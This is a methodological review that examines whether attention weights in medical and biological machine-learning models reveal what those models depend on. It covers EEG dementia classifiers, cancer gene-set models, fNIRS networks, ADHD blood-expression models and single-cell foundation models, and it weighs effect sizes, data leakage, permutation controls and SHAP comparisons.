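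In one patient with severe Alzheimer's disease, attention peaked during bursts of delta activity. In one healthy control, the attention curve was smoother and peaked when alpha activity was steady. Two chosen examples prove little, so Jiang and colleagues compared the whole groups. They cut five minutes of each person's recording into 58 overlapping stretches, or epochs, and combined the attention weights into one delta score per person. The scores were higher in Alzheimer's patients than in controls (Mann-Whitney p = 0.011). They conclude that the screening decisions rely on the slowing caused by the disease "rather than random artifacts".

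Combining the epochs by person was the right choice. Neighbouring epochs share half their data, and treating them all as independent would have turned 36 patients and 29 controls into 2,088 and 1,682 samples. Jiang and colleagues also computed each of the 88 people's attention scores with a separate network trained without that person's data.

The score is harder to interpret. The attention module assigns weights to moments in time, after earlier layers have mixed the alpha and delta signals, so a large weight at the fourth second applies to both bands. Jiang and colleagues don't explain in the main text how they turned these weights into a delta score. One obvious method would be to multiply the delta signal at each moment by the attention weight and add up the results. But if the delta signal averaged 0.6 in a patient and 0.5 in a control, a network that gave every moment the same weight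 would still produce scores of 0.6 and 0.5. The test would then detect a difference in the EEG even though attention had contributed nothing to it.

Agreement with known physiology doesn't show that attention weights reflect discriminative features either. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review, warns that clinical papers often confuse attention weights with measures of importance. Yet it credits attention with "genuine interpretability" for data recorded over time, and cites a model that gave delta waves more weight when it predicted deeper anaesthesia. Deep anaesthesia produces more delta activity, so the weights could change simply because the input does.

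### How large are the differences?

Jiang and colleagues report no effect size, but the p-value and group sizes are enough to estimate one. If the test was two-sided, a p of 0.011 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.81. For normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 0.68 corresponds to a d of about 0.7.

In the second stage, attention to one of the delta microstates was higher in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's disease, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.130). The same calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.62. If that were the true value, a study of this size would fail to find a significant difference about two times in three, so the result is weak evidence that the groups are alike. The classifier's predictions also barely separated the two dementias (an AUROC of 0.603), so there was little discrimination for attention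 to explain.

Patel, FitzGerald and Antoniades (2025), in *Decoding dynamic brain networks in Parkinson's disease with temporal attention*, list Cohen's d among their methods for comparing groups but don't report it for attention. The effect sizes they report compare their transformer's accuracy with that of other models.

The transformer in *A transformer-based multi-modal fusion framework for laryngeal lesion classification using contact endoscopy* combines clinical data, measurements of image texture, and features that a neural network extracted from images of the larynx. The network's features received 47.0 ± 7.1% of the attention in malignant cases and 37.2 ± 6.9% in benign ones. If the ± values are standard deviations and the groups are of similar size, Cohen's d is 9.8/7.0, or 1.4, and the AUROC is about 0.84.

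The difference is large, but the figures cover only cases the model classified correctly. If the model tends to misclassify malignant cases in which the network's features get little attention, leaving those cases out widens the gap. The other two inputs received less attention in malignant cases, by 6.5 and 3.3 percentage points. These are not separate findings, because the three shares must sum to 100%.

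Outside medicine, *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) reports a d of 0.952 for raw attention weights in image-generating models, without a confidence interval. If this figure came from 35 images, as in the paper's other tests, the uncertainty would be at least 0.4 in either direction. When the paper measured the overall strength of an attention layer's activity instead of the weights, d was only 0.043, with an interval from −0.298 to 0.398. The paper explains that overall strength does not capture where attention goes. That is reasonable, but it also means that readers cannot interpret a d "for attention" without knowing exactly what the researchers measured.

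### Gene sets chosen because they differ

In *End-to-End Multimodal Multiple Instance Learning for Cancer Histopathology Classification*, Shirae, Debsarkar and colleagues (2026) used transformer encoders to classify tumours from combined tissue images and gene expression data. They compared grade II and grade III gliomas (225 and 242 patients), two types of lung cancer (465 and 476), and two subtypes of breast cancer (402 and 108). They kept a fifth of the patients for testing.

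On the genetic side, each token is a gene set, a group of genes that biologists associate with one function, such as cell division. Shirae and colleagues recorded how much attention each gene set received in each test patient. They compared the two patient groups with Mann-Whitney tests and kept results with a p-value below 0.01 after correction for false discoveries.

In the gliomas, the significant gene sets included several involved in cell division, which fits the faster growth of grade III tumours. More surprisingly, attention to the "rheumatoid arthritis" and "amphetamine addiction" pathways also differed between the glioma grades, and attention to the "nicotine addiction" pathway differed between the lung cancers. Shirae and colleagues suggest inflammation, disrupted daily rhythms and smoking as explanations. These may be right, but a biologist could probably find a plausible explanation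 for almost any gene set on the list.

The p-values also give little idea of the size of the differences. With about 94 test patients in each lung-cancer group, an AUROC of only 0.61 could be significant at 0.01. For the gliomas, one version of the model had 950 gene sets, so the average weight on each was about 0.001.

A more serious problem is that every gene set the model could attend to had already been linked to the diagnosis. Before training, Shirae and colleagues compared gene expression between the same two groups of patients and kept only the gene sets that differed significantly.

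Attention weights can differ between patient groups just because gene expression differs between them. Suppose an untrained model uses the expression level of each of two gene sets as its attention score. The first set has a level of 0 in every patient, and the second has a level of 0 in grade II tumours and 1 in grade III tumours. Softmax gives the second set a weight of 0.50 in grade II and 0.73 in grade III. With enough patients, the difference between groups would be highly significant, even though the model has learned nothing and its final layer might ignore both gene sets.

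Shirae and colleagues don't say whether they left the test patients out when selecting gene sets. If they included them, chance differences among the test patients influenced which gene sets the model received. Suppose a gene set has no true difference between the groups but is selected because of a chance difference of 3.5 standard errors in the full sample. In the test patients alone, who make up a fifth of that sample, the expected difference would be 3.5 × √0.2, or about 1.6 standard errors, instead of zero. Leaving the test patients out would fix this, but the larger problem would remain, because many gene sets truly differ between these tumours and attention can track those differences in new patients too.

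### Shuffling the labels after training

Shirae and colleagues ran a second check on the gene sets that passed the first. They shuffled the diagnoses among the test patients, kept the trained model and the inputs fixed, and recalculated the differences in attention. The shuffled data rarely reproduced the original differences. They take this as evidence that the attention weights reflect "non-random patterns" linking the diagnosis to the inputs.

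The Mann-Whitney test had already shown this. With the model and inputs fixed, shuffling the labels changes which group each patient is assigned to but leaves the attention weights the same. The Mann-Whitney p-value is also based on how U would vary if the labels were assigned at random, so the shuffle is nearly the same test with a different statistic. It can reveal an inaccurate p-value, but gene sets that had just passed the Mann-Whitney test were very unlikely to fail it.

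The untrained two-set model would also pass both tests. Its weights are 0.50 in one group and 0.73 in the other, and random relabelling would almost never produce such a clean split.

Together, the tests show that attention to these gene sets differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, provided the selection did not use the test patients. They cannot show whether the difference comes from what the model learned or from the gene expression itself. Shirae and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in the paper, writing that they do not treat attention weights as direct biological indicators.

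### Controls that separate the model from its inputs

Three further experiments could help to distinguish these explanations.

As in the hypothetical EEG study, the researchers would compare the trained model's group difference with the differences in many untrained copies that have random weights. They should compare how far each AUROC is from 0.5 instead of averaging the AUROCs. Attention to a highly expressed gene set may rise in one random copy and fall in another, so the average could be 0.5 and hide the effect.

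**A model trained on shuffled labels** sees the same patients with randomly reassigned diagnoses, so it cannot learn what separates the two diseases. The researchers would then compare its attention between the real patient groups. If the difference were as large as in the original model, it would show that a model can produce such a difference without learning the diagnosis. This control is stricter than an untrained model, because training can make attention respond to prominent features of the data even when the labels are meaningless.

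To test whether the prediction depends on an attended gene set, the researchers could replace its expression with the average over all patients and measure the change in the predicted probability. They could do the same with the delta signal in the dementia study. *Interpretable self-supervised transformers for resting-state EEG analysis in Alzheimer's disease* describes a similar procedure that suppresses one EEG channel at a time and records the fall in AUROC.

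Shirae and colleagues came closest to a removal test when they trained versions of their model without any gene sets. For the gliomas, the AUROC was 0.685 with images alone and 0.763 with gene sets added. The gene sets as a whole improved classification, but this comparison cannot identify which ones mattered. Jiang and colleagues trained a version of their model without the attention module. Balanced accuracy on the three-way diagnosis was 49.6% without the module and 55.6% with it. This is evidence that the module is useful, but it doesn't show whether attention to delta waves contributed to the improvement.

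*MIL-O-PD*, a classifier that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from EEG and speech, shows how closely attention can follow a simple property of the input. In every subject, the tenth of EEG segments with the most attention had lower average signal energy than the rest. The paper suggests that the model gave less attention to segments with muscle activity, blinks and movement, which produce strong signals. If so, this may be sensible, but a group difference in attention could simply reflect how much the patients moved, as with the blinks in the hypothetical EEG study.

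### Removing attended inputs from a gait model

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Based Automated Clinical Gait Assessment From Kinematic Data*, tested their attention weights by removal. They used motion sensors to record 51 stroke survivors and 18 healthy people walking. Their model predicts the scores physiotherapists would give on 13 items of a standard gait scale. It is a graph convolutional network, which passes information between connected joints, not a transformer.

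They divided the inputs into eight groups: the positions and the angles of the upper leg, lower leg, foot and toe. For each test participant, they ranked the groups by attention, masked one group at a time, and measured the fall in the probability of the correct score. The table shows the average fall for the four items they report.

| Item | Highest attention | Second highest | Lowest attention | Average of the other groups |
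|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0792 | 0.0381 | 0.0015 | 0.0178 |
| 9 | 0.0754 | 0.0164 | −0.0001 | 0.0180 |
| 10 | 0.0375 | 0.0358 | 0.0277 | 0.0210 |
| 14 | 0.0655 | 0.0505 | 0.0077 | 0.0186 |

For item 2, masking the most attended group lowered the probability by about 8 percentage points, while masking the least attended group hardly changed it. Items 9 and 14 showed a similar contrast. For item 10, masking the least attended group had almost as much effect as masking the most attended one, and more than the average for the groups in between. The ranking was also imperfect for item 9, where masking the second group had slightly less effect than the average for the groups below it.

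This is more relevant to the model's decisions than a group test, but the evidence is limited. Gu and colleagues chose four items on which the model performed well and gave no significance test or measure of variation between participants. They also tracked the probability of the correct score rather than the probability of the score the model predicted. When the model is wrong, hiding the input that misled it could raise the probability of the correct score, which would make an accurate attention map look unfaithful.

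Gu and colleagues describe the attention module as used only during training, while the rest of the network makes the predictions. In that case, the weights can still indicate which inputs matter, as they do for three of the four items, but those inputs do not affect the score through the weights.

### Attention compared with itself

Kang, Elisabet and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer's Stage Assessment*, studied 19 people with Alzheimer's disease, 37 with mild cognitive impairment and 27 healthy controls. They used fNIRS, which shines near-infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen. They treated each of the 48 measurement channels as a point in a network and connected two channels if the complexity of their signals rose and fell together.

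Their main model is a graph attention network. Each channel takes a weighted average of information from the channels connected to it, with weights that sum to 1. The calculation resembles a transformer's, but a channel can attend only to those connected channels.

Kang and colleagues report that attention closely matched "statistically derived biomarkers" when they compared mild cognitive impairment with healthy ageing. They take this as evidence that the model relied on meaningful features instead of spurious correlations. But the comparison was circular, because the biomarkers also came from the model's attention. Kang and colleagues derived them by testing whether the importance of each connection differed between the groups, and for this model they defined importance as the average attention weight.

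The match was weaker in both comparisons that involved Alzheimer's disease, where no connection reached p < 0.05. If the attention maps and the t-tests were computed from the same numbers, a likely reason is that the maps show only the size of each difference, while a t-test also accounts for the variation between patients. The two rankings can diverge when the differences are small and noisy.

Even in the comparison with a good match, the differences may be due to chance. The ten leading connections had p-values from 0.001 to 0.014. Kang and colleagues don't say how many of the 1,128 possible pairs of the 48 channels they tested. If they tested them all, about 16 would have a p-value of 0.014 or less by chance.

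All ten connections received less attention in people with mild cognitive impairment. Kang and colleagues interpret this as reduced coordination between brain regions, but the impaired group's networks may simply have had more connections. Each channel's attention weights sum to 1, so they average 0.10 across 10 neighbours and 0.05 across 20. More connections would therefore lower the average weight even if the model weighted all neighbours equally.

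Two other experiments in the study are more informative. In the first, Kang and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses before training and repeated the entire analysis 5,000 times to test whether the same connections ranked highly in different parts of the cross-validation more often than chance would predict. On average, the lists of top-ranked connections from any two parts shared only about 10% of the connections that appeared in either. But some connections appeared in at least three of the five lists, significantly more often than with shuffled diagnoses. This is good evidence that the real diagnoses made the rankings more consistent. The experiment doesn't test whether the attention differences between groups simply follow the inputs, because Kang and colleagues did not compare the real groups in the models trained on shuffled diagnoses.

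In the second experiment, they removed the 10% of connections with the most attention. The model's F1 score, averaged over the three diagnoses, fell by 0.231, compared with an average of 0.026 when they removed the same number at random. The classification depended on these connections, but they need not be the ones that differed between the groups, because a connection can receive a large weight in everyone.

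Random removal may also be too easy a comparison. A channel with only two neighbours divides its attention between them, so its connections tend to have large weights. Removing the connections with the largest weights could therefore cut such channels off from the rest of the network. A fairer test would remove random connections from channels with equally few neighbours.

### Groups that differ in other ways

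A model can pass all three controls and still depend on something other than the disease. In the fNIRS study, the average age was 66 in the healthy group, 72 in the mild cognitive impairment group and 78 in the Alzheimer's group. A network that learned to recognise signs of age would change its attention during training, lose this ability when trained on random diagnoses, and perform worse without the inputs it used. Kang and colleagues report no significant correlation between age and their complexity measures, but the tests they used to compare attention weights do not adjust for age.

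Jiang and colleagues matched their groups better for age. Of the 36 Alzheimer's patients, 13 were men, compared with 18 of the 29 controls, but they describe the groups as well matched for sex because the difference was not significant.

Data preparation can also introduce a difference between groups. In one of the two datasets that Patel and colleagues used, the recordings covered 48 brain regions in people with Parkinson's disease but 45 in healthy controls. For experiments that removed some types of input, they kept the first 45 regions in both groups. Unless the three regions missing from the controls' recordings came last in the list, the same position could hold different brain regions in patients and controls.

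The paper doesn't report whether its main analysis, where the model reached an AUROC of 0.97 on this dataset, used trimmed data. The best result in the trimmed experiments was 0.75, although those models also had less training and fewer types of input. If the main analysis used untrimmed data, the number of regions alone could have revealed the diagnosis.

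## Small gene-expression studies: attention compared with other importance measures

Researchers can also check attention against other measures of what the same model depends on, as Jain and Wallace did for text. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis* (Ali, October 2026) compared attention with two such measures in a study of gene activity in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Genes with more attention tended to rank somewhat lower on the other two measures. However, the model may not have learned to recognise ADHD, which makes the disagreement hard to interpret.

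### Predicting ADHD from blood

The data came from *Biomarker discovery in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* (McCaffrey, St. Laurent and colleagues, 2020), which measured gene activity in the blood of 76 children and teenagers, 39 with ADHD and 37 without. The participants included 16 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had ADHD. Identical twins share almost all their DNA, so inherited differences are unlikely to explain a difference within a pair.

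Ali trained a graph attention network, the type of model Kang and colleagues used for Alzheimer's disease. The 300 genes form a network in which two genes are linked if their activity is strongly correlated or their proteins are known to interact. Each gene can attend only to the genes linked to it, as in that study.

### How leakage inflates results

Leakage occurs when information about the test participants influences training. Ali used five-fold cross-validation, training on about 60 people and testing on the remaining 15 or so in each of five rounds.

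Choosing genes is a common source of leakage. If researchers include the test participants when picking the genes that differ most between groups, chance differences among those participants can make the model seem to work on new people. Shirae and colleagues' cancer study may have had this problem. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by predicting young people's attention problems from brain scans. Selecting features using only the training participants gave a correlation of 0.01 between predicted and actual scores, while using all participants gave 0.48.

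Ali selected the 300 most variable genes separately in each fold, using only the training participants. This selection does not use the diagnoses, so including the test participants in this step would probably have inflated the results much less than in Rosenblatt and colleagues' experiment.

Ali also kept both twins of each pair in the same fold, so that the model could not benefit from matching a test participant to a twin in the training data. In 563 twin pairs, Rosenblatt and colleagues found that ignoring family structure raised the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.04. In the ADHD data, splitting the pairs might even have lowered the score, because the twins have opposite diagnoses and a model that matched them would tend to predict the wrong one.

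Fixing such problems changed which genes seemed important far more than it changed the accuracy. Before the corrections, five genes that earlier research had linked to ADHD were densely connected in the attention map and appeared in at least four of the five folds, and removing them sharply reduced performance. After the corrections, only one of the five genes remained in the map, and it appeared in two folds. Ali also corrected how the data combined different versions of the same gene, so it is unclear how much of the change came from fixing the leakage.

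One data leak remained because the network went through the training data 150 times and Ali kept the version that scored best on the test participants. With only about 15 people in each test, the best of 150 versions is likely to score well partly by luck.

### Did the model learn anything?

On one split of the data, the graph attention network reached an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.37 to 0.53 for five standard methods. The comparison favoured the network because its best version was picked using the test participants, whereas the standard methods had no such selection.

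Ali then repeated the cross-validation with 20 different splits. The average AUROC was 0.624, compared with 0.599 for a similar network without learned attention weights. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the p-value overstates the evidence because all 20 splits reuse the same 76 people. The reported 95% confidence interval for the 0.624, from 0.605 to 0.643, has the same problem because it describes variation between splits. An interval reflecting uncertainty about the wider population would be roughly 0.50 to 0.75 for an AUROC of this size in 76 people.

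Ali got a clearer result from a permutation test, shuffling the diagnoses 150 times and training a new model each time. This tested whether the real diagnoses helped the model learn, whereas Shirae and colleagues had shuffled the diagnoses only after training. Models trained on shuffled diagnoses had an average AUROC of 0.613, above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Under matched conditions, models trained on the real diagnoses averaged 0.644, and about a third of the shuffled runs did at least as well (p = 0.327).

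Ali suggests that choosing the version that scored best on the test participants may help explain why the shuffled average was so high. The standard deviation of the shuffled results was 0.072, so the real AUROC would have needed to be about 0.73 to be significant at the 5% level.

### The estimate that 159 people were needed

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. To estimate how many participants would have been enough, Ali converted the AUROC of 0.624 to a Cohen's d of about 0.45, using the formula given earlier for normally distributed scores. The usual sample-size formula for 80% power and a 5% significance level is

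n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

This gives about 79 people per group. Ali reports a total of 159 and estimates that the actual study had a power of 49%.

The sample-size calculation assumes that chance performance is an AUROC of 0.5, but shuffling the diagnoses gave 0.613. Converting 0.613 the same way gives a d of 0.41, for which the formula would require about 190 people, even though shuffled diagnoses contain no real effect to detect.

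More generally, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) argue in *The Abuse of Power* that calculating power after a nonsignificant result does not help to interpret it. When the calculation uses the observed effect, the p-value completely determines the power, as University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* explains. For example, a t-test with a d of 0.45 and groups of 39 and 37 has a p-value of about 0.055. A p-value that close to 0.05 always corresponds to a power of about 50%, so the figure of 49% adds no information beyond the p-value.

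Ali calls the estimate exploratory and acknowledges that it could reflect either a real effect that the study was too small to confirm or no meaningful effect. Conventional tests didn't settle this either, as no gene differed significantly between people with and without ADHD in the full group, among the 44 unrelated participants or within the twin pairs, even at a false discovery rate of 10%.

### Permutation importance and SHAP

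Ali compared attention with two measures that change the model's inputs.

Permutation importance is the fall in performance after shuffling one feature. Ali took a trained model, shuffled one gene's values among the test participants, and recorded how much the AUROC fell, averaging over 20 shuffles per gene in each fold. The measure is coarse because the test sets are small. With eight people with ADHD and seven without, there are only 56 pairs to compare, so the AUROC changes in steps of about 0.018.

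SHAP divides a single prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, the method from game theory that Shida and colleagues used to select features. Suppose a model predicts a 50% probability of ADHD with neither of two genes as input, 60% with only gene A, 70% with only gene B and 90% with both. Gene A raises the prediction by 10 percentage points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 15. Gene B raises it by 20 or 30, which averages 25. The two values sum to 40, the whole difference between 50% and 90%.

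For n genes, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of genes other than i, |S| is the number of genes in S, and v(S) is the model's output when given only those genes. The first bracket is the fraction of all gene orders in which exactly the genes in S come before gene i. With 300 genes there are too many sets to try, so software estimates the values from a sample of them.

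A trained network still needs a value for every gene, including those treated as unknown. Sarpong and Commey describe two common ways to fill in the unknown values. One uses values from other people regardless of the known genes, and the other uses values that typically accompany the known ones. Suppose the model uses only gene A, but gene B always has the same value as A. B gets no credit under the first method and half the credit under the second. This matters in gene studies because many genes have strongly correlated activity.

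Correlated features also make SHAP rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining a model with a different seed can change which feature ranks highest, and that 68% of 77 public datasets showed this kind of instability.

SHAP and permutation importance can disagree without either being wrong. SHAP measures how much a gene changes the model's output, whether or not the output is correct. If a model depends heavily on a gene unrelated to ADHD, that gene will have large SHAP values, but shuffling it will not reduce the AUROC on average. In Ali's results, TMEM68 had high SHAP values but made no positive contribution to performance.

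### Attention compared with the other measures

Ali ranked the genes by each measure and compared both the top 20 and the full rankings.

| Measures compared | Genes shared by the top-20 lists | Rank correlation over 475 genes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and permutation importance | 0 | −0.35 |
| Attention and SHAP | 0 | −0.22 |
| Permutation importance and SHAP | 2 | 0.27 |

There are 475 genes because different folds selected different sets of 300.

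The top-20 lists contain little information. Two unrelated lists of 20 genes from the same 475 would share 0.8 genes on average. They would share none about 42% of the time and two or more about 20% of the time, so the two genes shared by SHAP and permutation importance could easily be a coincidence.

The negative correlations are more surprising, because unrelated rankings should have a correlation near zero. Ali reports p-values below 0.0001, but these are calculated as if the genes were independent, which they are not.

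Among each method's top 100 genes, the correlations with attention were even more negative, at −0.57 for permutation importance and −0.41 for SHAP. But selecting top genes can itself create a negative correlation, because a gene on only one of two top-100 lists ranks high by one method and usually much lower by the other. If Ali included every gene on either list, even two unrelated rankings of the 475 genes would have a correlation of about −0.58. Ali doesn't specify how the lists were combined, so the correlations over all 475 genes are better evidence.

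### Why the correlation might be negative

Ali suggests that attention reflected a technical factor, such as the total amount of RNA in each blood sample. Several of the genes with the most attention were more active in people whose marker genes for several unrelated blood cell types were also highly active. A technical factor that affects many genes at once would explain this better than a change in one cell type.

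The suggestion is plausible but untested. A single pattern accounts for 52.5% of the variation in the data, so many genes probably follow it. Ali does not report whether genes that received little attention follow it less. Removing that pattern from the data and retraining the network would show whether the same genes still received the most attention.

Ali also mentions the graph's structure as a possible cause, and this is a serious possibility because of how the study calculated attention. Each gene's score was its average attention weight over all its links. Suppose gene A receives a weight of 0.05 from each of 40 genes, and gene B receives 0.25 from each of only two. Gene B has the higher average, but gene A's total is 2.0 and gene B's is 0.5, so gene A probably has more influence on the output. Well-connected genes could therefore have low attention scores and high importance on the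 other measures, even if every gene divided its attention equally among its neighbours. Adding up the weights each gene receives, instead of averaging them, would be a simple check.

### What disagreement means when the model may have learned nothing

Permutation importance measures how much a gene contributes to a model's correct predictions, so if the model predicts no better than chance, the ranking is mostly noise. The scikit-learn documentation page *Permutation feature importance* therefore recommends checking a model's predictive power first, and warns that features with low importance in a bad model could be very important in a good one.

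This objection applies less to SHAP. Even a useless model computes its output from its inputs, and a faithful explanation should identify the inputs that changed the output. The correlation of −0.22 between attention and SHAP is therefore some evidence that attention, as Ali calculated it, was a poor measure of which inputs affected this network's output. It is much weaker evidence about networks that have learned their task.

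Importance measures also commonly disagree in models that perform well. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attention with five other importance measures in DistilBERT, a small transformer trained to classify text. The average Kendall's τ between attention and the other measures ranged from 0.05 to 0.27 across measures and datasets. But two versions of SHAP agreed with each other even less, at 0.04 to 0.18.

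Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other measures. They recommend asking people whether explanations match their intuition, but that would test plausibility rather than faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey instead recommend first checking that the methods explain the same output and treat missing features in the same way. Ali's three measures would fail this check because one averages internal weights, one divides up individual predictions, and one records changes in the AUROC over a group of people.

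### No overlap in the psilocybin study

*A Transformer-Based Delta Expression Encoder for Psilocybin Transcriptional Response* (Jayakumar, 2026) compared attention with genes already known to respond to a drug. The transformer predicts whether each of 510 genes in mouse brain cells becomes more active, less active or neither after a dose of psilocybin or ketamine. On a measure of accuracy that gives more weight to the rare genes that change, it scored 69.4%, while always predicting no change would score 32.7%. The model had therefore learned more than the ADHD network, but its detailed results cover all 588 training examples, so they do not show how well it would do on new animals.

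Jayakumar compared the 30 genes whose attention varied most over time with the genes that responded most clearly to psilocybin in one type of neuron. None of the 30 was among the responsive genes at 1 hour or 72 hours after the dose. The reported p-value was 1.0 at both times.

That p-value is the probability of getting, by chance, at least as many shared genes as observed. When the observed count is zero, this probability is always 1, so it isn't strong evidence that attention and drug response are unrelated.

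Chance alone would have produced an average of only 1.3 shared genes at 1 hour and 0.7 at 72 hours. These averages imply that about 22 and 12 of the 510 genes counted as responsive. If K genes are responsive, the probability that a random list of 30 contains none of them is

P(0) = C(510 − K, 30) / C(510, 30)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This gives 26% at 1 hour and 48% at 72 hours. The test could therefore never have shown that attention avoids responsive genes, because even the most extreme result is common by chance.

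The comparison also had little power to show that attention favours responsive genes. A significant result would have required four shared genes at 1 hour or three at 72 hours. If responsive genes were twice as likely to be on the attention list as chance would predict, the 1-hour test would have detected this only about a quarter of the time.

The result still limits how large the effect could be. If attention made responsive genes more than about 2.2 times as likely to be on the list at 1 hour, a count of zero would occur less than 5% of the time. At 72 hours, the limit is about four times. The data are therefore evidence against a strong preference for responsive genes but are compatible with a moderate one. Jayakumar reports that lists of 50 and 100 genes led to the same conclusion. These longer lists are better tests because a random list of 100 would include about 4.3 responsive genes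 at 1 hour and 2.4 at 72 hours, but the paper doesn't give the counts.

The choice of attention score may matter more than the length of the gene list. Jayakumar ranked genes by how much their attention changed over time, not by how much attention they received. Each mouse could be measured only once after the dose, because researchers had to kill it to examine its brain. The model therefore failed to learn the known time course of the drug response, so changes in its attention over time were unlikely to identify the genes involved.

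Both studies would be easier to interpret with a positive control, in which the researcher adds an effect that a good measure should find. In the ADHD data, for example, Ali could assign half of the participants to an artificial group, raise the activity of ten genes in that group, and repeat the whole analysis. If SHAP and permutation importance ranked those ten genes highly and attention didn't, that would be good evidence against attention. If none of the three measures found them, the study would be too small to judge any of them.

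## Single-cell models: attention compared with simple gene statistics

The psilocybin study could check attention against only a few dozen responsive genes. Experiments that silence hundreds of genes, one at a time, allow a much larger test. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used such experiments to evaluate scGPT and Geneformer, two transformers whose attention weights biologists interpret as showing which genes control which. Attention predicted the results of the main experiments no better than a plain correlation, and much worse than a simple measure of how much each gene's expression varies.

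### Reading a gene network from attention

A gene is active, or expressed, when the cell copies it into RNA. Some genes carry instructions for transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and raise or lower the activity of other genes. A gene regulatory network is a map of these links. Geneformer's developers write in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* that researchers can use such maps to find the key regulators in a disease and treatments that would return the network to normal.

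Geneformer and scGPT were trained on measurements of gene activity in many millions of individual cells. Each gene is a token. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by activity and learns to fill in hidden genes, while scGPT receives activity levels and learns to fill in hidden levels. The training data doesn't include which genes regulate which. But if a transcription factor's activity helps predict a target's, the model might learn to put a large attention weight between the two, so researchers use the weight as a score for a regulatory link. Two reviews from 2026, *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* and *Foundation models in omics research*, describe this as a normal use of the models.

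A simpler alternative to attention is to correlate the activity of two genes across cells. But correlated genes may not regulate each other, because a third gene may control both. Aguirre, Spence and colleagues (2025) state in their title, *Coexpression is more often due to coregulation than edges*, that shared control is the more common reason for correlation ("edges" are direct links).

CRISPR experiments provide an outside check because they change a gene's activity and record what follows. CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) silences a chosen gene, and CRISPR activation (CRISPRa) makes it more active. *A multiplexed single-cell CRISPR screening platform enables systematic dissection* (Adamson, Norman and colleagues, 2016) describes Perturb-seq, which silences different genes in different cells of one pool. Sequencing each cell's RNA then shows which gene was silenced in it and how the other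 genes responded. Most of Kendiukhov's data came from *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, which applied the method to about 2,000 genes in K562, a leukaemia cell line.

### Attention against correlation and variance

For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 other genes by their attention score with it, using Geneformer's attention in 2,000 untreated cells. The AUROC measured how well this ranking separated the genes that responded to the silencing from those that didn't. The test covered 280 silenced genes, which averaged about 56 responding genes each.

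The attention scores came from layer 13 of Geneformer's 18 layers. Kendiukhov had chosen this layer in advance because it best matched known regulatory links in brain cells. Although Geneformer was trained on about 100 million cells, its attention scores did no better than correlations computed from 2,000 cells (average AUROC 0.704 versus 0.703, p = 0.73).

Either figure might have passed for evidence of regulation, since both are well above 0.5. But ranking genes by their variance alone gave an AUROC of 0.88. Average activity gave 0.84, and the dropout rate, which is the share of cells where sequencing detects no RNA from the gene, gave 0.81. (These three figures come from a subset of 151 silenced genes, for which correlation scored 0.696.)

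Variance is a property of one gene, so it ranks the genes in the same order whichever gene the researchers silence, and it cannot contain any information about which genes regulate which. It still predicts which genes will respond because, as Kendiukhov explains in the essay *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, highly variable and highly active genes tend to respond to almost any disturbance. Suppose one gene responds in 60 of 100 experiments and another in only one. Always ranking the first above the second will be right about 99% of the time when just one of them responds, even with no information about the silenced gene.

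### The value that attention adds

A poor predictor can still be useful if it contains information that better ones lack. To check whether attention does, Kendiukhov trained a logistic regression that used a gene's variance, average activity and dropout rate to predict whether it would respond when another gene was silenced, then retrained it with the attention score added. Both versions were tested on silenced genes they had not seen in training. There were 559,720 pairs of genes, from 280 silenced genes and 1,999 possible responders.

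The table shows the results for K562 and RPE1, a retinal cell line in which Kendiukhov repeated most of the analysis on more than 1,100 silenced genes. The RPE1 attention scores come from layer 15.

| AUROC | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three single-gene statistics together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to the three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

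Adding correlation to the K562 regression lowered the AUROC by 0.002. Results were similar with more flexible models and harder tests, including tests where both the responders and the silenced genes were unseen. The largest improvement was 0.009 in the area under the precision-recall curve, a relative gain of less than 4%.

Kendiukhov argues that 559,720 observations give the test more than 99% power to detect a change of 0.005. That count overstates the evidence, because the pairs come from only 280 experiments and the same genes appear in all of them, like the repeated recordings in the EEG example. The confidence interval, which runs from −0.001 to 0.000, is more convincing because it comes from resampling whole experiments.

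The RPE1 column also shows why comparing attention with correlation alone can mislead. Attention beat correlation there by 0.09 but added nothing to the single-gene statistics.

### Matching similar genes

Matching is a more direct way to control for variance and activity. For each gene that responded, Kendiukhov picked five genes that did not but had a similar variance, average activity and dropout rate. If attention merely gives more weight to variable genes, it should no longer separate the two groups.

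Attention's AUROC fell from 0.704 to 0.609 in K562 and from 0.747 to 0.568 in RPE1. Correlation's AUROC fell to 0.574 and 0.561, respectively. Single-gene properties therefore accounted for most, but not all, of the apparent signal. The K562 scores had a standard deviation of 0.121 across experiments, so the average of 0.609 is about 15 standard errors above chance.

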